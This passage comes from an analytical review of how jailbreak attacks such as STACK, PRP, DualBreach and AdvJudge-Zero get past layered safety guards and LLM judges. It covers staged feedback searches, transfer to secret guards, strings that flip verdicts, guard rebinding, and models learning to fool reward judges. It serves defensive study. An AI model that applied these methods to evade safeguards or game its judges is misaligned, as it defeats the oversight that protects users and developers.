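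So the attack depends on feedback. The library's chatbot might show a fixed notice when the input guard blocks a question, apologise in its own words when the primary model declines, and break off when the output guard blocks the answer. A reader who gets the apology then knows that the question passed the input guard. McKenzie and colleagues assume that the attacker can send prompts only to the whole pipeline and sees no scores, but can tell which layer stopped each prompt.

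The order of the search follows from that assumption. A block at the input hides what the later layers would have done, so the attacker has to get past the input guard first. McKenzie and colleagues began with PAP, the persuasion attack, because it rewords requests without feedback. They then searched for $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ on the reworded requests, and finally for $\Delta_{\text{out}}$. A yes-or-no verdict on one request gives a search little information, so they tried each candidate on a batch of requests and scored it by the share that got through.

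Attacking the output guard took 436 of the 507 hours of processor time. PRP's search bypasses the primary model, but this attacker has no separate access to the output guard, so every candidate for $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ needed new answers from the primary model. The whole attack cost about $1,000 at cloud prices, not counting the considerable expense of working out how to run the search.

### A prompted chat model beat the purpose-built guards

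To test STACK fairly, McKenzie and colleagues needed a pipeline that simpler attacks could not already break. They compared six guards, placing each on both the input and the output of Qwen3-14B, an open chat model. They attacked these pipelines with PAP, with ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside a harmless-looking task, and with Best-of-N, which keeps trying small random changes to the spelling and capitals. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful requests on many subjects, and ClearHarm, the collection of weapons requests that have no innocent reading.

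| Guard on both sides | StrongREJECT: PAP | StrongREJECT: ReNeLLM | StrongREJECT: Best-of-N | ClearHarm: PAP | ClearHarm: ReNeLLM | ClearHarm: Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% | 25% | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 1% | 0% | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 4% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 2% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
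| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 33% | 20% | 3% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prompted Gemma 2 model had the lowest or joint lowest rate in every column. It even beat ShieldGemma, which Google made by fine-tuning the same base model for moderation.

These results are not enough to conclude that fine-tuning a guard is a waste of effort. The instructions for the prompted guards told them to ignore any context that the user claims, and included a worked example of a dangerous question presented as an academic exercise. Persuasion attacks use very similar framing, so the instructions had in effect prepared the prompted guards for PAP. Guards that normally read the prompt and the answer together had to judge the answer with the prompt left blank. The instructions don't fully explain the results, however, since Qwen3-8B with the same instructions did worse than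 ShieldGemma in four of the six columns. Luo and Han report that earlier comparisons of jailbreak defences consistently found no single defence that was best overall, and three attacks are too few to show that Gemma 2 is an exception.

McKenzie and colleagues also find it worrying that most of the pipelines did worse on ClearHarm, the more dangerous collection. For PAP, much of that difference comes from the primary model. With Llama Guard 3 in place, PAP's success rate rose from 47% on StrongREJECT to 77% on ClearHarm, but the unguarded rate also rose, from 65% to 99%. The guarded rate was therefore 72% of the unguarded rate on StrongREJECT and 78% on ClearHarm. The ReNeLLM results are harder to explain this way. WildGuard cut that attack's success rate from 76% to 4% on StrongREJECT but did not reduce it on ClearHarm.

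### What STACK did to the strongest pipeline

The attack targeted the pipeline in the table's last row, which uses Gemma 2 as both input and output classifier. Like the other pipelines, it refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. That set includes questions that models often refuse by mistake, so ordinary users might see fewer refusals.

PAP alone succeeded on 0% of ClearHarm requests, while STACK succeeded on 71%. For the one request the researchers traced through the guards, STACK lowered the input classifier's score from 0.9998 to 0.014 and the output classifier's from 0.9964 to 0.0019, both below their cut-offs.

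The 71% figure comes from the best of four complete attacks. McKenzie and colleagues ran 20 searches for the first string and kept three results, then ran 60 searches for the second and took four promising combinations to the final test. The four differed noticeably in success, even though their parts had all worked individually. A real attacker would also keep the best of several attempts, so this is a reasonable way to measure the danger, but it is a poor estimate of what a single run would achieve. The figure is also probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the winner using the same requests on which they report its success. The strings do seem to generalise, since the search used requests from outside ClearHarm.

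A request also counted as a success if any of 40 rewordings worked. If every attempt had the same chance of working, a chance of about 3% would be enough to reach 71% after 40 attempts. Some requests are surely easier than others, so the average chance was probably higher, but the 71% figure is still compatible with most attempts failing.

Without guards, PAP succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm requests, 28 percentage points more than STACK did with guards. McKenzie and colleagues take this gap as evidence that pipelines give partial protection. They also ran the STACK prompts without guards, a comparison the PRP experiments lacked. STACK still did worse than plain PAP, and the best attack succeeded almost as often with guards as without them, so the guards were stopping few of the harmful answers it obtained. Most of the shortfall came from the primary model, which had to process two strange strings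 and an instruction to repeat one of them, and sometimes gave a less helpful answer or drifted off the subject.

PRP's worked examples had the opposite effect and made the primary model more compliant. In STACK the additions interfere because the search handles the parts almost separately. When it looks for a string that fools a guard, it doesn't check whether the answer is still useful. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a later version could add this check to the search. That might remove much of the remaining protection, so the 28 points shouldn't count as a stable property of the pipeline.

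McKenzie and colleagues repeated the experiment on StrongREJECT and with three other primary models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and the success rate stayed above 30% in every case. An attack built on a different pipeline succeeded 33% of the time on ClearHarm, though the researchers chose its strings by testing them on the target's individual guards.

### Optimising against the guard and the model together

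DualBreach takes the interference between the parts seriously from the start. It looks for one prompt that satisfies both models, by minimising a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$$

The first term is large when the guard classifies the prompt as unsafe. The second is large when the primary model is likely to refuse or unlikely to comply. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

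Gradients can guide this search because the guard reads the prompt directly, rather than the primary model's answer to it. However, the attacker needs the weights of both models, or of substitutes for them. Huang and colleagues use an open chat model in place of the primary model. When they can only query the guard, they train an imitation of it on its verdicts. STACK needs no substitute guard, and its strings work across many requests, while DualBreach optimises a new prompt for each request.

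Before any of this optimisation, DualBreach has a language model rewrite the request. The model starts from the harmful answer the attacker wants and works out an innocent-looking prompt that might lead to it. Llama Guard 3 mostly let these disguised requests through.

When Llama Guard 3 checked the prompts to GPT-4, DualBreach succeeded on an average of 93.67% of requests across the three collections, compared with 88.33% for PAP. It also needed fewer queries per success, 1.77 compared with 3.43. Adding Llama Guard 3 to the output as well reduced DualBreach's success rate only from 91% to 90%, but reduced PAP's from 80% to 67%.

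The joint optimisation seems to account for very little of this, judging by the single-attempt results that Huang and colleagues publish. Averaged over four primary models and three collections, the disguised request alone succeeded 62% of the time and the full attack 66%. The disguised requests passed Llama Guard 3 about as often with the optimisation as without it. The experiments are convincing evidence that a good disguise gets past this guard, but only weak evidence that joint optimisation works better than attacking the layers in turn.

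The success rates of 94% for DualBreach and 71% for McKenzie and colleagues' attack come from tests too different to show which attack is stronger. DualBreach faced Llama Guard 3, a much weaker guard than the prompted Gemma 2, as PAP's results against both show. Its scoring was also more lenient. An answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success if a grading model gave it at least 0.4 out of 1 for harmfulness, while McKenzie and colleagues accepted only answers with full marks. Neither paper runs the other's attack, so neither gives a direct comparison.

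### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

McKenzie and colleagues also tried the staged approach on two commercial systems from 2025. Claude Opus 4's responses explicitly showed which component had blocked a request, and in GPT-5 the timing and form of the block revealed it. The researchers found a separate weakness in each layer and combined them. Against Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning turned off, one fixed template obtained harmful answers to 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all of them when a language model could also reword the questions. They also report harmful answers from GPT-5, but no success rate.

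These attacks differed from STACK as described above. PAP didn't work on Claude Opus 4, and people found the starting points by hand. The automated search failed when it started from nothing, because the guard blocked every candidate and the researchers couldn't tell which had come closest. Once they had found a trick that worked some of the time, the search could make it reliable. GPT-5 also had slower checks, which detected the harmful conversation only after the first full answer and then tightened the controls on later ones. McKenzie and colleagues say their exploratory searches sent so many harmful prompts that they would have lost their account without Anthropic's approval for the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

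The lack of a starting signal may no longer protect such systems. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe a fully automated attack whose only feedback is whether a classifier flagged each query. They report that it defeats both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier.

### Do more layers multiply the protection?

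The case for a second guard usually rests on the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the chance that one input gets past two layers as

$$\text{ASR} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of getting past each layer, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the matching standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two events. If each guard misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%.

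STACK changes a different part of this formula by raising $p_1$ and $p_2$. Once an attacker has strings that pass each guard 90% of the time, at least 80% of prompts pass both, whatever the correlation. Guards with unrelated mistakes are a good defence against attacks that weren't designed for them, but a much weaker one against an attacker who can study each guard in turn.

Alotaibi and Ahmed cite STACK but don't repeat it. They surrounded Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected chat model, with seven safeguards and attacked the whole system. Without safeguards, their search for harmful prompts succeeded 74% of the time. One of the seven, a trained guard that read both the prompt and the answer, cut this to 3% on its own. All seven together cut it to 2.3%, which is too close to 3% to count as an improvement. The full set also left 83 of 100 harmless prompts unanswered, compared with 26 for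 the guard alone.

Without the guard, the other six safeguards let 57% of attacks through. When the researchers attacked each of the six separately, only 47% of requests got past every one of them, so testing single layers made the assembled pipeline look safer than it was. The strong guard let through 3% under the first attack but 19% under a second, in which a language model keeps rewriting its own prompts, even though the second attack had a thirtieth of the search budget. Because that guard checked both input and output, the study can't show what an input check adds to an output check.

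## Does it help to keep the guard secret or to use a different model?

A second guard helps most when it misses different attacks from the first and when an attacker can't study it. Developers can try to achieve this by building the guard from a different model than the one it protects and by keeping it secret, so that nobody outside can query it or read its weights.

Keeping the guard secret might help because attackers can't tune text to a guard they can't query, and using a different model might help because two models with different training should fail on different inputs. The library could buy its chatbot from one company and its spoiler guard from another, without telling anyone who supplied the guard. A reader would then have to find "marmalade quartet" without testing it on the guard, and there would be no obvious reason for a phrase that confuses the chatbot to confuse the guard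 too.

### What two layers miss together

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks let only 1% past both if they fail independently. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the full 10% get through and the second layer has added nothing. In general, two layers can't miss more together than the better one misses alone:

$$P(\text{both miss}) \leq \min(p_1, p_2)$$

Layering safety techniques looks extremely powerful if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether safety techniques share failures, gives an example in which independence lowers the chance of total failure to one in ten billion.

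Layers can miss the same attacks without having anything in common, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that one attack in ten is hard, and that each layer misses 82% of the hard attacks and 2% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, the share that gets past both is

$$0.1 \times 0.82^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.068$$

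or 6.8%, almost seven times the figure that simple multiplication gives.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much the mistakes of recent models overlap. The judges had to check AI agents' actions before they ran and block dangerous ones, such as deleting a database. A judge should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 test actions. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5% of those 560. Both missed the same 5.2%, so each caught only about half of what the other missed. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%.

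Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of attacks that all the layers miss, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. For two layers, $n$ is 2 if they fail independently and 1 if they have equal miss rates and always fail together. For Haiku and Opus, $n$ is about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of an independent layer.

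Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs of Claude judges scored between 1.22 and 1.32 when referrals to a human reviewer were counted as misses. A DeepSeek judge, tested on 431 of the 560 actions, scored 1.26 when paired with GPT-5.5 and between 1.32 and 1.34 when paired with the Claude judges. GPT-5.5 did slightly better when paired with the Claude judges, at 1.34 to 1.44, but Yang had no record of the prompt settings or model version used for GPT-5.5's verdicts and doesn't treat the difference as a benefit of mixing companies.

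Models from different companies also make similar mistakes on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has stated any connection between the models. A developer therefore can't tell from the supplier's name whether a guard is independent.

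It is unclear how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the attacks. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards and found a correlation of 0.62 between the sets of requests that succeeded. No pair of their seven safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Switching to a guard from a different family won't remove whatever overlap the attacks themselves cause.

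### Attacks on guards that the attacker couldn't query

None of Yang's test actions came from an attacker who was tuning text to the judges. The transfer experiments test secrecy more directly, because the attacker in them tunes text on models other than the judges.

In 2024, Mangaokar and colleagues tested PRP against guards that they had not used in the search for its perturbation. They ran the search on four small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families. The table shows success rates before and after adding PRP.

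| Primary model and request | GPT-3.5 guard | Gemini-Pro guard | Llama2-70B guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, PAP | 0% → 80% | 50% → 74% | 56% → 78% |
| Vicuna-33B, PAP | 12% → 88% | 56% → 80% | 64% → 80% |
| Guanaco-13B, PAP | 4% → 84% | 46% → 78% | 50% → 76% |
| Mistral-7B, plain request | 13% → 80% | 4% → 59% | 8% → 66% |
| WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, plain request | 8% → 80% | 9% → 66% | 9% → 61% |
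| WizardLM-Falcon-7B-Uncensored, plain request | 19% → 85% | 13% → 67% | 17% → 53% |

The GPT-3.5 column is the strongest evidence against relying on secrecy. That guard had stopped PAP almost completely, and a more compliant primary model would only have given it more harmful answers to block. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from the perturbation, although the loose success criterion may inflate it. The PAP results for the other two guards are weaker evidence because both already let through about half of the answers or more.

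Keeping the guard secret made some attacks less successful. For plain requests with Llama2-70B as the guard, PRP's success rates were 23 to 25 percentage points lower without access to the guard than with black-box access. With PAP, they ranged from 6 points lower to 4 points higher.

The test also made the attack easier in two ways. The guards used the same published template, so the search probably gave its stand-in models the same instructions that the secret guard received. A real developer could keep both the instructions and the model secret. The stand-ins also had some connection to GPT-3.5, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which might explain why the perturbation transferred best to GPT-3.5. Companies have since replaced the 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro, so the percentages are out of date, but they show that an attacker can defeat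 a guard without being able to query it.

McKenzie and colleagues tested the transfer version of STACK on guards whose model and prompt template differed from those it was tuned on. They tuned the attack strings on a proxy pipeline that the attacker fully controls, with Qwen3 models as guards. The target pipeline used Gemma 2 guards with longer instructions and worked examples, which the proxy's guards lacked. The strings raised PAP's success rate on ClearHarm against the target from 0% to 33%, compared with 71% when the attacker could query the target.

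The 38-point gap is only a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. The transfer attack used 15 hours of processor time and the direct attack 507, so a larger search might have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, the researchers picked the best strings by trying them on the target's individual guards, which an attacker without access couldn't do. They argue that such an attacker could compare strings by sending them through the whole pipeline instead. That would take more queries than the 40 rewordings per request that the finished attack needs, giving the developer more chances to notice.

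McKenzie and colleagues failed to transfer a string that works at the start of an answer, so they put the string for the output guard at the end. A guard that scores the answer as the primary model writes it would reach the harmful text before that string, and they conclude that their transfer attack would fail against such a guard. PRP's perturbation, which stood at the start, did transfer, but to much older guards.

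Transfer can also fail almost completely. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altered images that make guards flag harmless inputs as unsafe. The images worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they were made for and at most 3.7% of the time on any other. The paper attributes this to the guards' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers the model can process. This is the best evidence here for using different models, but it comes from images and from an attacker who did not want the attack to transfer. The paper's example is a competitor who wants to disrupt a rival's service without harming their own guard. PRP's search used several stand-in models because its attacker did want the attack to transfer.

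A guard behind a public chatbot is also never completely secret, since anyone who uses the chatbot sees some of the guard's decisions. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that imitation guards trained on the behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 still predicted the real guards' decisions well on a kind of attack absent from their training data. An attacker could then tune text against the imitation, as Huang and colleagues did in DualBreach.

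### A judge of the same kind as the primary model

If attacks can transfer between unrelated models, a guard built from the same kind of model as the primary one should be even easier to attack. McCauley and Schulz (2025) make this argument in *Same Model, Different Hat*, written for HiddenLayer, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that built-in guards are insufficient. They tested Guardrails, a framework that OpenAI had released that month and describes as production ready. Some of its checks use a language model as the judge.

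With the default settings, the judge flagged McCauley and Schulz's jailbreak with 95% confidence, above the 70% cut-off. They then added text aimed at the judge. The judge's reported confidence fell below the cut-off, and the primary model gave a harmful answer. Similar text on a web page got past the check on an agent's tool use. They conclude that if the primary model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a judge of the same type will be too, and one text can compromise both.

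Almost two years earlier, OpenAI (2023) had warned developers in *How to use guardrails* that language models used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself" and that one prompt injection could evade both the guardrail and the base model.

McCauley and Schulz's demonstration shows that the weakness exists, but not that it comes from using a judge of the same model family. They give examples rather than a success rate, and they didn't repeat the attack with a judge from another family. Their added text exploited the way the judge reported its confidence. The same trick might work on any judge that reads the attacker's text and writes its own score, though some families may resist it better. Using different families doesn't guarantee protection either, since STACK broke a pipeline in which a Qwen model answered the user and Gemma models guarded it.

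OpenAI's guide recommends combining language-model guards with fixed rules or more traditional machine-learning models. Yang's results give this advice some support. A layer of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and Opus missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. By the measure under which two Claude judges counted as 1.3 layers, this pair counted as about 2.1.

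But an independent layer can still be weak. The patterns missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and other subjects they hadn't been written for. On a set of risky code from another research team, the combinations of patterns and judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. An attacker who knows the patterns can also write something that doesn't match them. If the library blocked every answer that contains "the doctor did it", a reader could ask for the murderer's profession spelled backwards.

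Making one layer more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the whole system, either. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which cut the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. The new patterns caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

### Should developers publish their guards?

In late 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight guards, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which apply whatever written policy a company gives them. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reports that David Krueger, a professor of AI safety at the research institute Mila, said open guards help attackers as well as defenders, because they make it easier to find ways around these and similar safeguards. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some problems in the short term, but he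 also expected that defences would become hard to get around over time.

Mavroudis's argument is worth taking seriously because much of what researchers know about weak guards comes from open ones. McKenzie and colleagues could compare six guards only because they could run all six themselves. If a company keeps its guard secret, outsiders can't include it in such a comparison, and customers have to trust the company's own tests.

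Publishing a guard leads to stronger guards only if developers fix its flaws faster than attackers exploit them, and there is little evidence that they do. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, PAP succeeded more often against Llama Guard 4 than against Llama Guard 3, so publishing one version doesn't ensure that the next will be more robust. The tests don't show how well either version would have held up if Meta had kept it secret.

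Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers might as well have open tools that stop the less determined. He mentioned a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time, but the article gives no details for checking this. The STACK results suggest that secrecy can still make a determined attacker less successful. Copying a universal perturbation also takes no skill, so one expert with the weights of a widely used guard could find one and supply it to many less determined attackers who couldn't have found it themselves.

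A developer can publish a guard's design and test results while withholding its weights and training data. McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping models closely related to the guard private as well, and either fine-tuning the guard on private data or building it from a base model that isn't public. A company that adopts an open guard could fine-tune it on its own private data, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't test how much private data it takes to stop an attack from transferring.

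### The missing test of independent guards

No experiment covered here isolates the benefit of an independent guard. Such an experiment would keep the primary model, attack and search budget the same while comparing equally accurate guards from the primary model's family, from another family and from a different type of system. It would also test each guard against attackers with and without access to it. The transfer tests in PRP and STACK changed several of these things at once. STACK's target also used Gemma 2 for both guards, so its results can't show whether two unrelated guards would have resisted attack for longer.

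Developers can also make a model different on purpose. *AnchorRep* (2026) trains a model to push its internal representations away from patterns that attacks exploit across models. On Mistral-7B, this cut the success of attack suffixes reused on new prompts from 51.3% to 1.8%. However, that result concerns transfer between prompts on a primary model, not transfer of an attack from one guard to another.

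The studies of overlap leave the same gap. Yang tested only general-purpose chat models as judges and used no adaptive attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attacks, but only one of their seven safeguards blocked most of them, so they had no second strong guard to compare it with.

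## What makes a judging model return the wrong verdict?

Text that reaches a guard helps an attacker only if it exploits a weakness in the guard. Researchers have found several weaknesses that it might exploit, mostly in judges that grade an answer's quality or correctness rather than its safety. How much these weaknesses matter in a pipeline also depends on whether the primary model would reproduce the text that triggers them, which researchers have mostly not tested.

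### Phrases that raise a score

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, added one short fixed phrase to the end of many different texts and asked language models to score them, typically from 1 to 5. Where they could see the judge's probabilities, they used the expected score:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, P(k \mid x)$$

Here $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $k$ for text $x$. Suppose the library holds a competition for the best book review. For a dull review, the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the scores 1 to 5, so the expected score is 3.0. If an added phrase changes those probabilities to 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the expected score rises to 4.6, although the review is no better.

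Raina and colleagues built their phrases one word at a time, each time keeping the word that raised the average score most. PRP uses a similar search for its perturbation, but with the probability of "No" instead of a score. Raina and colleagues used FlanT5-xl, a small open model, as the judge in their search. Adding four words raised its average score for summaries from 3.73 to 4.74, and for chatbot replies from 2.93 to 4.63. Nearly every text with the phrase then ranked above all competing texts.

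Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool. The best phrases raised a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase has to work against whatever text it is compared with, which is harder than raising a single score. The format itself seems to matter. FlanT5-xl agreed more closely with humans when it compared summaries than when it scored them, which could also explain why it was harder to fool. But when it judged how well a reply continued a conversation, it agreed with humans equally well in both formats, and four words still raised the score from 3.02 to 4.32 while raising the chance of winning by only four percentage points.

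This is bad news for guards, which also judge each text on its own.

The phrases also worked, though unevenly, on larger models not used in the search. They transferred well to Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 when those models judged how well a reply continued a conversation, less well when the models judged overall quality, and with mixed results on summaries. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to the shorter phrases, possibly because the longer ones had begun to exploit quirks of FlanT5-xl.

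### The gap between "Yes" and "No"

We can describe what a phrase has to do more exactly when the judge has only two possible answers. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) studied judges that read a question, a response and a reference answer, then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the response is correct. "Yes" means approval for these judges, but a guard that checks whether a text is harmful approves it by answering "No".

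Before a language model chooses its next token, it has reduced everything it has read to a list of numbers, the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. Each possible next token has its own list of weights, which the model combines with $\mathbf{h}$ to give that token a raw score $z$. The verdict depends on the gap between two of these scores:

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}} = (\mathbf{w}_{\text{No}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{Yes}})^{\top} \mathbf{h} + b$$

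The constant $b$ doesn't depend on the text. The judge answers "No" if $F$ is positive and "Yes" if it is negative. Because a model turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, $F$ is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{No})}{P(\text{Yes})} = e^{F}$$

When $F = 2$, "No" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Yes". A string that lowers $F$ by 3, to $-1$, makes "Yes" about 2.7 times as probable as "No".

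The same scale can be used to measure how far an attack must move a guard's score. For the jailbroken answer that McKenzie and colleagues traced, the output classifier's score had to fall from 0.9964 to below 0.011. If those scores are the classifier's probability of "harmful" out of the two answers, an attack had to shift the gap between the answers by about 10, and STACK shifted it by about 12.

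In the formula, the weights of the two answer words are the same for every input, so a string that reliably moves $\mathbf{h}$ in one direction will push every verdict the same way. This may be why one string can work on many inputs. Li and colleagues measured how successful strings changed the hidden states of three models. A single direction accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in these changes, and on average the changes pointed away from "No" more than random ones would.

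This pattern is weaker support than it seems, because any string that turns "No" into "Yes" must lower $F$ and therefore point away from "No" to some degree. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and present the pattern as a description of the strings, not as the cause of the wrong verdicts.

Unlike earlier searches, AdvJudge-Zero takes its candidates from the short sequences a language model would be likely to write where a solution should go. It then checks which of them the judge approves. Searches guided by gradients tend to produce gibberish, and Raina and colleagues could detect many of their own phrases by how unnatural a language model rated the text. AdvJudge-Zero's strings are at most seven tokens long, and a language model rates them as far more natural than strings found using gradients.

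### How often the strings work

Li and colleagues first used each string as the entire response, then tried a harder test in which the string followed a wrong answer. The table gives averages over four question sets, mostly mathematical.

| Judge | String is the whole response | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (based on Llama 3) | 86% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91% | 27.5% |
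| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 6% | 0% |
| Master-RM (based on Qwen2.5-7B) | 6% | 0% |

The right-hand column is closer to an attack on a guard, where the harmful answer has to stay in place. Without an added string, the judges approved at most 2% of the wrong answers, so nearly all of these approvals come from the string.

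However, both columns count a success if any string in a large pool works. For a pool $\mathcal{A}$ and $N$ test inputs, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } A \in \mathcal{A} \text{ makes the judge approve input } i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The pool for Omni-Judge held about 830 strings. If each one worked on just one wrong answer in a thousand, independently of the others, the pool would still succeed on

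$$1 - 0.999^{830} \approx 0.56$$

or 56% of them, almost the published figure. The real strings are not independent, so the typical one probably does better than that, but the 58.1% can't tell us how much better.

In the easier test, the string that had worked on the most questions during the search succeeded 32.7% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B on one collection of maths problems. The top ten strings together reached 61.5%, and the top 70 reached only 71% because they mostly worked on the same questions. The full pool of 936 reached 99.85%. An attacker who can retry hundreds of times and see each verdict faces odds like those of the full pool. PRP relies on one perturbation for every request, so it is more comparable to the single string.

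The right-hand column may also understate the danger. The search kept strings that worked as a whole response, and Li and colleagues then placed them after wrong answers. A search that included the wrong answer from the start, as PRP's search does with harmful answers, might have found strings that work better in that position. The wrong answers were also short, each a stock sentence giving the answer to a different question, so it's unclear how well the strings would work after a long, detailed text.

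Li and colleagues read the results as a split between model families, with Llama-based judges vulnerable and Qwen- and Gemma-based judges mostly robust, but the evidence for this is weak. Qwen3-30B's 23% is too close to Llama-3.2-3B's 27.5% to separate the two with 200 test inputs each, and Qwen3-30B was also tested against a larger pool of strings. That leaves Omni-Judge as the only clear outlier. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests 15 attacks and ten judge models and finds that no family is uniformly robust.

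### Two weaknesses under one name

Omni-Judge and Qwen3-30B seem to fail for different reasons. Li and colleagues repeated the test in which the string is the whole response, using strings from other model families and excluding any that contained formatting symbols, role names or words such as "answer" and "yes". Omni-Judge's false approval rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Most of the strings that had fooled it imitated the markers that separate speakers' turns in a chat system, or other parts of the judge's input format.

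Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. When the whole response was one everyday word of agreement, the model approved it between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the collection, while still approving at least 99.9% of correct answers. A filter can remove stray formatting, but removing ordinary words would also damage honest answers.

The strings also worked on a judge with a different kind of output. Li and colleagues found them using a small Llama model that answered yes or no, then tried them on a 70-billion-parameter model that scores responses from 1 to 5. The test collection marks these responses as bad, but the larger model gave 37.7% of them a score of 4 or more even without the strings. With the strings, that share rose to an average of 80.9%. The average uses only the most successful string of each length, so a typical string would do worse.

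### Would a primary model write these strings?

Li and colleagues were mainly concerned with strings that a model might learn to write without any attacker. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many responses and the rewarded ones become more likely. If a judge decides the reward, the model can learn to write strings that fool the judge.

To test this, they trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Over 20 training runs, the judge approved 13,190 wrong responses. About 88% of these were empty, so the model had mostly learned to write nothing. Only about 2% resembled the strings that imitate a chat format. These proportions depend heavily on one run, which produced 5,629 of the wrong approvals after its responses had become empty. When Omni-Judge decided the reward instead, the small model never began to write the strings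 that fool Omni-Judge, even though they are natural enough for a model to write.

In an attack on a pipeline, the prompt would supply the string and the primary model would only have to repeat it. Seven tokens should be easier to copy than PRP's 20, particularly if they are common words. At the 99% accuracy per token assumed earlier, a model would copy all seven correctly in 93% of answers. Imitations of chat markers may be harder to get to the guard, despite being short, because a model normally stops writing when it produces the marker that ends its own turn, and the software around it may remove such markers before the guard reads the answer.

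Nobody has measured how well AdvJudge-Zero's strings work against a safety guard after passing through a primary model. The researchers themselves inserted the strings into the responses, and they left safety guards out of the study.

### Getting the judge to grade a different text

A judge may also answer the wrong question. It receives the developer's question and the text under evaluation as one input, so if the text resembles another question with its own text to grade, the judge may answer that question instead of the developer's. This may be how the strings that imitated Omni-Judge's input format fooled it.

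*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes target rebinding, in which added content changes which text the guard grades but not the standard it applies. Suppose a message to the library's chatbot contains a spoiler, followed by an imitation of the guard's task that gives a decoy sentence about opening hours as the text to check. The guard correctly finds no spoiler in the decoy and lets the whole message through.

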